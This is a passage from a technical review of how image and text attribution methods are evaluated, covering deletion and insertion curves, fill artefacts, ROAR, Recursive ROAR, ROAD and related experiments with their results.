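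Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16's predicted class, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. The TIS method removes many different subsets of a transformer's patches.

| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 s |
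| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.17 s |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.6 s |
| AHA, no refinement | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 s |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.55 s |

Without refinement, AHA did slightly better than MDA in about a thousandth of the time, but not as well as TIS. With three refinement steps, it had the best areas in the table. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA without refinement beat Grad-CAM overall, by 0.417 to 0.352, although Grad-CAM had the better insertion area. The times exclude training, which took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors and must be repeated for each new classifier. Including training, AHA had used less total time than MDA after about 1,200 photographs and less than TIS after about 14,000.

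Without refinement, AHA's ranking is single-pass, since the explainer fixes the order before anyone removes a region. A method can therefore do well on these curves without recomputing importance for each photograph. Interactions still affect the ranking, because the explainer learns during training, from more than a million photographs, which combinations of regions tend to matter. So the main fault of an occlusion or gradient ranking may be that it computes its scores from the full image alone. The fixed order may matter less, since a greedy search also ends with one.

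Measurements on the individual photograph are still needed despite this result. Refinement relies on them, and three refinement steps raised the overall figure from 0.473 to 0.527. Schinagl and colleagues didn't compare AHA with a greedy region search such as LIMA or PhaseWin, so it remains open how much worse a ranking from one forward pass performs than those methods.

A trained explainer may learn what usually matters for a class and overlook what this classifier uses in this photograph. To test this, Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every ImageNet training photograph of sunglasses and trained a ViT-B/16 further on the altered dataset. Its accuracy on sunglasses with a circle rose to 100 per cent. They then applied an explainer trained on the original classifier. Without refinement, its maps showed the usual features of sunglasses. Over up to five refinement steps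 on the altered classifier, the maps shifted towards the circle.

This evidence comes from outside the curves and favours querying the classifier on the photograph itself, but it is slight. It consists of example pictures for one class, with no count of how often the circle came first, and the explainer without refinement could not detect that the classifier had changed.

### The same methods under other tests

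Schinagl and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other tests, which shows how far the results depend on the choice of test. The MDA protocol uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence, with blur for insertion and black for deletion. ROAD, the test from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, fills hidden pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours. Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed MAS in 2024, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, because ordinary removal tests use only the order of the scores. MAS also uses their size.

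| Test | TIS | MDA | AHA, no refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA protocol | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.716 |
| ROAD | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |
| MAS | 0.230 | 0.497 | 0.471 |

Higher is better in every row, and all three rows use the same photographs and classifier. MDA beats TIS by 0.059 under MDA's own protocol but loses to it by 0.045 on ROAD. This is the result to expect if the circularity objection is right and part of MDA's advantage comes from the test it was built for. AHA still beats TIS on ROAD, but its lead shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. The two tests use slightly different scales, so the change in order is stronger evidence than the sizes of the gaps. ROAD is still a removal test, so a good score shows only that a ranking holds up when the removed pixels are filled in differently.

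On ViT-B/32, the maps of MDA and AHA also match hand-drawn object outlines better (average precision 0.796 and 0.790) than those of TIS (0.705). Schinagl and colleagues take this as a sign that AHA's maps aren't a product of the training objective. However, a map can follow the outline of a dog without showing what the classifier used. AHA's explainer is built on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, which may supply the outlines regardless of what the classifier does.

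A further experiment applied maps made for one classifier to another. On ViT-B/16, MDA's insertion area minus its deletion area fell by 24 per cent, from 0.624 to 0.473, when the maps came from ViT-B/32. AHA's fell by 9 per cent, from 0.715 to 0.650. MDA's loss is to be expected if its search exploits peculiarities of one network, but maps for ViT-B/32 are also coarser, because its patches are twice as wide. AHA's smaller loss may mean that its maps depend less on such peculiarities, or that they describe the objects in the photograph more than they describe the classifier.

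### A small set instead of a full order

Many uses of an explanation need only a few decisive regions. The best set of eight regions may not be the first eight of any greedy ranking, so *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* also presents TRACE, which searches directly for a set of fixed size. With 64 superpixels, there are about 4.4 billion sets of eight. TRACE draws 32 of them at random and runs the classifier on each with only the chosen regions visible. It then makes the regions in the seven best sets more likely to be drawn and repeats the process. After five rounds, or at most 160 classifier runs, it returns the best set it has tested.

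This search can find the head and wing of the bird whose parts count only together, even though neither part is useful alone. Any draw that contains both scores at least 8, and both then become more likely to be drawn in the next round. TRACE can't guarantee that its set is the best, because it tests only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

The set can also start a full ranking, which greedy search then completes. This gives a rough idea of how much greedy search loses in real photographs. The table shows averages for 100 ImageNet photographs that the network CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly.

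| Start of the order | Insertion area | Deletion area | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search throughout) | 0.839 | 0.108 | 4,112 |
| Random set | 0.825 to 0.827 | 0.129 to 0.143 | about 3,700 |
| CoPAIR | 0.865 | 0.125 | 3,653 |
| TRACE | 0.872 | 0.120 | 3,733 |

So some orders have an insertion area at least 0.033 higher than that of greedy search, and TRACE found them with fewer runs. The gain is modest and varies with the network. On larger samples, TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101 and from 0.668 to 0.685 for CLIP's version of that network, where CoPAIR did better with 0.704. Even a random start does little harm, which suggests that greedy search can recover from a poor beginning.

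Deletion scores became worse with both TRACE and CoPAIR. With 64 regions and one run per candidate, greedy insertion takes 2,080 runs. The greedy search here took about twice as many, so it probably scored both insertion and deletion. The other two methods chose their starting sets only by the score with those regions visible. Some of their gain in insertion may therefore come from favoring insertion over deletion, not from a better search.

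TRACE's sets also corrected mistakes by models that answer questions about images. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B saw only the chosen regions, it answered 255 of 270 questions correctly, compared with 196 for the better of two heatmap methods. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the figures were 288 and 211 out of 300. This test is also circular, because the search looks for regions that make a given answer more probable, and the test then measures whether the model gives that answer. Someone must also decide beforehand which answer to search for.

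TRACE also requires the size of the set to be chosen in advance, and this choice affects which regions it returns. When it searched for eight regions, the top four shared only 43 per cent of their members, on average, with the set it found when searching for four. When it searched for sixteen, the overlap fell to 28 per cent. Some of this difference may be chance, because the method samples at random and a redundant image can contain many sets that are almost equally good. Either way, the four regions it returns are one possible explanation among several.

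## Does a change in importance come from the classifier, the data or the way of removing?

In the partial-overlap bird, hiding the head raises the wing's drop from 1 to 5, and only the classifier's scoring rule can cause this rise. In a real photograph, the same rise has other possible causes. The classifier may treat the head and the wing as alternatives, which is the interaction that recomputed rankings are meant to find. But the rise may also be a removal artefact, a change in the score caused by the stand-in rather than by the loss of the region's content. And if the experimenter trains a new classifier on photographs with the heads hidden, the wing may become important because the data contain the same evidence in both regions. The new classifier can learn to use wings even if the original ignored them and, without retraining, would continue to do so.

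### How a stand-in can imitate an interaction

Covering features can create an apparent interaction even when a classifier simply adds 3 points for a head and 3 for a wing. If one grey rectangle lowers the score by 0.5 just by being there, and two together lower it by 2, covering the wing lowers the score by 3.5 on the full image but by 4.5 once the head is covered. The formula then gives an interaction of −1. If one rectangle lowers the score by 2 and two together lower it by 2.5, the interaction is +1.5. The artefact can therefore look like redundancy or synergy, depending on whether the second rectangle lowers the score more or less than the first.

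A penalty that is the same for every region doesn't change the order of importance. The order becomes unreliable when the penalty from grey is larger in some regions than in others, or when the score has fallen so low that the remaining drops are too small to compare.

Both problems get worse as removals accumulate. After one removal from a 14 by 14 grid, more than 99 per cent of the picture is still the original photograph, but after 150 removals about three quarters of it is fill. Occlusion makes only one removal at a time, while the removal loop makes its later choices on pictures that are mostly fill, and greedy insertion makes its earliest and most influential choices on such pictures. Recomputing importance accounts for the changing context, but the results then depend more on how the classifier behaves on strange images.

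Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show that greying out parts of a photograph can push a classifier towards a few particular classes. They ran LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels, on 200 photographs, with 500 partly grey copies of each. ResNet-50 classified about 20.5 per cent of the copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-wood, a kind of mushroom. If predictions were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, these three would get 0.3 per cent. When an inpainter, a network that fills gaps with plausible content, replaced the grey, the predictions were spread almost evenly. The original class often had a probability near zero in the grey copies regardless of which regions were hidden, so comparing the copies revealed little about individual regions.

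One of their photographs shows a freight car, which the network originally identified with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.39, while greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The network may rely on the background, but part of the second drop probably comes from the grey, because the drop was often smaller when the inpainter filled the same areas. The results therefore don't establish that the background matters more than the car.

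### Grey, blur, noise and inpainting

A good fill must remove the region's evidence and leave a picture that the classifier can handle normally. Agarwal and Nguyen compared four fills on 1,000 bird photographs. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, filled the outline, and measured how often the Inception-v3 network still named the right species.

| Fill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
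| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring removed the least evidence. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire image still left an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but accuracy can fall either because the picture contains no evidence of a bird or because the noise confuses the network. Inpainting is the better choice because it lowered accuracy nearly as much and the pictures looked much more natural. Some of the remaining 8.9 per cent accuracy may come from the surroundings, since the background can be evidence of the species.

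Inpainting itself affects measured interactions. When a square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter drew the missing part again. The small drop that followed doesn't prove the part is unimportant to the classifier, because the inpainter put the evidence back. If an inpainter redraws a head beside a visible wing and a wing beside a visible head, the two will look redundant even if the classifier is purely additive, as in the earlier example with an interaction of −5.5.

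Agarwal and Nguyen also found that their inpainter failed when it had to generate a background from the object alone. On 50 bird photographs, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. It had learned to fill a hole in an otherwise complete scene. So the method works less well as a deletion sequence goes on, even though natural-looking pictures matter most near the end.

The choice of fill also affects methods that recompute importance. One of Agarwal and Nguyen's methods hides the two cells with the largest gradients in a 28 by 28 grid, then two more at each step, until the class probability reaches chance. Replacing blur with inpainting lowered its deletion area from 0.153 to 0.131. The deletion test itself set pixels to zero, so the improvement doesn't come from using the same fill in the search and the test. The error in locating objects barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.0 per cent.

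The MoXI experiment dropped patches from a vision transformer's input, which avoids the choice of fill, but a transformer trained on complete grids of 196 patches may still respond oddly to only eight. The general objection is that masked images differ from the training data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites Hooker and colleagues (2019) and Jain and colleagues' work on "missingness bias" (2022) for this objection.

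### Subtracting the effect of covering an equal area

If any stand-in can disturb the classifier, an experimenter can measure the disturbance and subtract it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, did this for networks that watch an ultrasound video of the heart and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They wanted to know whether the networks use the ventricle. A black patch would be a signal of its own in an ultrasound image, so they filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from other tissue in the same video. They then did the same to an equal area elsewhere:

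effect of the ventricle = |change when the ventricle is replaced| − |change when the control area is replaced|

Replacing the ventricle changed a convolutional network's estimate 6.0 times as much as replacing the control area, but only 2.0 times as much for a transformer. In 62 per cent of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the area highlighted by its heatmap had a clearly larger effect than the control area, compared with 13 per cent for the convolutional network. The two networks had differed by only 18 per cent on the usual check, which measures how far the heatmap overlaps the ventricle.

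The fill is random, so Han and Kim repeated the measurement in two independent batches of three draws. The reliability was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means the random draws add no noise.

Han and Kim also found a clear case of redundancy. The transformer depended on the ventricle, but this showed only when they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames of each clip. When they replaced it in only the two frames where doctors had outlined it, the effect was 0.95 times that of the control, because the other 30 frames still supplied the same information. That result alone would have suggested that the transformer ignores the ventricle.

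In a sequence of removals, the control has to be repeated at every step. Suppose a patch of sky carries no evidence for the additive classifier. Covering the sky lowers the score by 0.5 on the full image and by 1.5 once the head is covered. Subtracting these from the wing's drops of 3.5 and 4.5 gives 3 both times, so the false interaction disappears. Subtracting the original 0.5 both times would leave drops of 3 and 4, and the wing would still appear to gain a point of importance.

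An area chosen as a control may also hold evidence, and a fill may do more harm in the middle of an object than at the edge of the picture. Han and Kim studied estimates from video, not image classification, so their ratios don't measure how large artefacts are on ImageNet.

### Removing, retraining and testing

A different remedy is to make masked images familiar by training on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", and Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, set out the steps:

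1. Train a classifier and compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 30 per cent of them, with a neutral value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other percentages.

If accuracy is lower than after random removal, that is evidence in favour of the importance maps. The new classifier was trained on images with holes, so a fall in accuracy is no longer likely to come from unfamiliarity with them. But it is a different classifier from the original, and its accuracy depends on the evidence left in the data.

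Suppose the original classifier recognises birds only by their heads, so a correct map ranks the head first. ROAR covers the head in every image and trains a new classifier, which learns to use wings instead. Accuracy stays high, and the correct map looks useless. Low accuracy after retraining therefore supports a map, but high accuracy can mean either that the map is wrong or that the data are redundant. According to Song and colleagues, the original ROAR study noted this possibility but did not observe it in practice.

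### Recomputing after each retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, did find such cases in text. Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks the most important tenth of the words, retrains, computes importance again with the new network, and masks the next tenth. Suppose a film review calls the film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it". Ordinary ROAR may mask "great" and then mask "the" instead of "liked", because the first network did not need "liked". A network retrained without "great" has to use other words to detect the sentiment, and a faithful importance measure should then rank "liked" highly.

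This resembles recursive feature elimination, except that it removes the most important features first.

Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features. Four carried the same signal, and the rest carried none. They used the weights of a linear model as importance scores. Recursive ROAR produced exactly the same curve as the correct removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

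They then tested four importance measures on eight text datasets with two kinds of network, an LSTM with attention and a pretrained transformer (RoBERTa). Their summary score is the area between the random-removal curve and the measure's curve, divided by the largest possible area. A score of 100 means that performance collapses at once, and a score of zero means that the measure is no better than random. The table shows the scores of the plain gradient and of Integrated Gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation here.

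| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 57 | 11 | 58 | 26 |
| Film reviews | 3 | 33 | 25 | 35 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19 | −14 | 51 | 57 |
| Questions that need three facts | 73 | 26 | 34 | −28 |

No importance measure was consistently best. The hospital records average about 2,200 words and are highly repetitive, and only Recursive ROAR, which recomputes importance, could show that the gradient was better than random on them.

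In a smaller experiment on the questions that need three facts, masking the top tenth of the words by gradient all at once, about 30 words, left RoBERTa's performance at 65 per cent. Masking only 10 words, but retraining the model and rescoring the words after each one, lowered it to 30 per cent. The 10 removals did more damage because each word was chosen after accounting for the earlier removals. This is among the most direct measurements of the benefit of recomputing importance, though it includes the effect of retraining and uses text rather than images.

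Recursive ROAR can still underrate a good importance measure. Importance scores in these tests explain the true label, so the pattern of masked words can reveal it. If "bad" is masked in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the retrained network can learn that rule. RoBERTa's performance on the three-fact questions rose slightly when 60 per cent of the words were masked. Recomputing the scores partly helps, because "bad" should then rank high in the positive reviews and be masked there too.

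Madsen and colleagues point out a more basic limit. Every step trains another network, so the result applies to an architecture and a dataset, and can't be used to validate an explanation of one particular trained model.

### Erasing regions to find the whole object

A similar loop for photographs appeared four years earlier, for a different purpose. In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) wanted to outline objects using only labels such as "dog", without hand-drawn outlines. A classifier's heatmap is a poor outline because it often covers just the most distinctive part. Adversarial erasing therefore trains a classifier, paints over the strongest region of its heatmap with the average colour of the training images, and trains again. After a dog's head is erased, the retrained network highlights the body. The erased regions together form the outline.

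They used photographs of 20 kinds of object. At each step, they recorded how badly the classifier fitted its training images. They also recorded how well a segmentation network trained on the erased regions outlined objects at that step, measured as the percentage overlap with the correct outlines.

| Erasing steps | Classifier's training loss | Average overlap | Overlap for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
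| 1 | about 0.05 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| 2 | about 0.08 | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| 3 | about 0.10 | 50.9 | 64.1 |
| 4 | about 0.15 | 48.8 | 59.7 |

The loss rose slowly, so the photographs still contained usable evidence after the most distinctive part was removed. By the fourth step, little of the object remained in some photographs, and the classifier used the surroundings instead. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only the regions from the first three steps.

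Wei and colleagues' loop maps the evidence that a network could learn from the data. The sequence of heatmaps does not show one classifier's order of importance, because the heatmaps highlighting the head and the body come from different networks. The network that highlighted the head may also have used the body as an alternative, or it may have ignored it. Showing that network a picture with the head covered would test this, but they had no reason to do so because they wanted the object's outline, not an explanation of the classifier.

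Even that conclusion needs some care, because the loss comes from the training images, which a network can partly memorise. A hole in the shape of a dog's head is also itself a clue that the picture shows a dog.

### Information in the shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measures how much such holes reveal about an image's class. The researchers computed importance maps for CIFAR-10, turned them into black-and-white masks marking the pixels to remove, and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A classifier retrained under ROAR can therefore do well by using the shape of the removed areas.

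The researchers describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that A reveals about B. For an altered image, its class and the mask:

I(image; class) = I(class; image | mask) + I(class; mask) − I(class; mask | image)

The left side limits the accuracy of a retrained classifier. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask provides by itself, and the last is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known.

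Suppose there are two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and a good map removes the object completely. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, but the mask identifies it, which is 1 bit. If the fill is plain grey, the mask is visible in the filled image, so knowing the mask separately adds no information and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The retrained classifier then classifies every image correctly, and the good map fails the test. If the fill hides the mask perfectly, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as it should be.

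ROAD ("remove and debias") is designed to hide the mask. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. A detector network found pixels with a plain fill almost without error, but made many more mistakes with ROAD's fill.

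The new fill changed how attribution methods ranked. With a plain fill, the rankings of eight methods under "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" had a correlation of about zero. One of the four Integrated Gradients variants ranked last among the four in one test and first in the other. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The two rankings need not agree fully, since the two removal orders test different things.

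ROAD's fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders under ROAD's fill, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 under the plain fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33 and means the test measures the original classifier again.

These experiments removed scattered pixels from small pictures, with a check on larger photographs of food. ROAD's fill is likely to hide large regions less well than single pixels, because averaging from the edges of a whole superpixel inward produces a smooth patch that a network could probably detect.

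### Blurring a map improves its score

Song and colleagues found a weakness in both ROAR and ROAD by blurring importance maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses neither the photograph nor the classifier, so it can't add information about how the classifier works, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, across three datasets. Another simple filter, which gives each pixel the highest value in its neighbourhood, improved the scores in 74 and 76 comparisons respectively.

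This is probably because removing a solid block destroys more evidence than removing scattered pixels, as in Qin and colleagues' photograph of a ship. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of 200 bird species, retraining the classifier each time.

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels removed | Accuracy, one random rectangle removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
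| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle scores much better as an explanation under ROAR, although neither choice is based on the classifier. Among real attribution methods, the roughness of the map accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

This doesn't prove that blurred maps are worse, because blurring a noisy map of a smooth pattern can make it more accurate even though it adds no information. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score isn't evidence of a more informative map, and they recommend reporting the roughness alongside the score. The bias should matter less when methods rank the same superpixels or patches, because they all then remove blocks of the same size. Adjacent blocks may still have an advantage over scattered ones.

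### Keeping the important regions instead

Cai and colleagues identify another source of distortion, the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and leaves those with negative scores in place. A negative score often means that a feature supports another class more strongly than the true one, but such a feature can still help to recognise the true class. The softmax function makes this common. A region that raises the logit for "bird" a little and the logits of other classes more will lower the probability of "bird" and get a negative score, although it is partial evidence for a bird. After retraining, the features with negative scores can keep accuracy high. With 90 per cent of the features removed, three gradient methods all did worse than random under ROAR on three small datasets.

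Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores solves this problem but not the problem of redundancy. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. If a network can recognise birds by either head or wing, keeping only the head leaves accuracy high, so a map that finds the head but misses the wing still scores well. This means the test can't detect when a map has missed an alternative feature.

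To stay closer to the original classifier, they also retrained only its last layer. This used a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time, which made it about 100 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, they ran this test both ways, keeping the important features and removing them, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with noise |
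|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the convolutional network but hardly better than random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest interaction as one possible cause. For example, if both inputs to the function (x − y)² rise together from 0 to 1, they are equal all along the path, so both gradients stay at zero and Integrated Gradients scores each input zero. Yet setting either input back to 0 on its own changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the path off the line where the effects cancel, which may be why the noisy version does better.

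It is only weak support for these tests that they rank Integrated Gradients above simpler methods on the small datasets, as theory predicts. The tests are partly meant to check whether the theory holds in practice, and in Madsen and colleagues' experiments the plain gradient often did better. Cai and colleagues also object to sophisticated fills such as ROAD's, because many attribution methods define importance relative to a particular blank image. A test with another fill measures a removal that the method was not designed to describe.

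### Which procedure answers which question

Retraining and the equal-area control address different confusions, so an experimenter may need both. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird, and the experimenter covers the bird's head.

| What is true | Original classifier, head covered | Original classifier, equal area covered elsewhere | New classifier, trained with heads covered |
|---|---|---|---|
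| It uses either the head or the wing | right | right | right |
| It uses only the head, but wings also identify birds | wrong | right | right |
| It uses only the head, and nothing else identifies birds | wrong | right | wrong |
| The stand-in confuses it, though the wing would be enough | wrong | wrong | right |

Retraining alone can't distinguish a classifier that ignores wings from one that is confused by a grey patch, because the retrained classifier succeeds in both cases. Covering an equal area elsewhere in the image does distinguish them. Only testing the original classifier with the head covered shows whether it can use the wing instead.

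Recomputed rankings address how one trained classifier depends on combinations of regions, so the classifier should stay fixed. The experimenter can repeat the equal-area control after each removal and check whether the order stays the same when the removed regions are filled differently. Recursive ROAR and adversarial erasing are suited to measuring how much alternative evidence a dataset offers, for instance before training a network that has to handle hidden objects. ROAD and the keep-and-retrain tests compare attribution methods over many images, but they can't confirm that the map of a single photograph is accurate.

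Real results are also less clear-cut than the table. Scores fall gradually, and a new classifier may still succeed in the third row by recognising the outline of the missing head.
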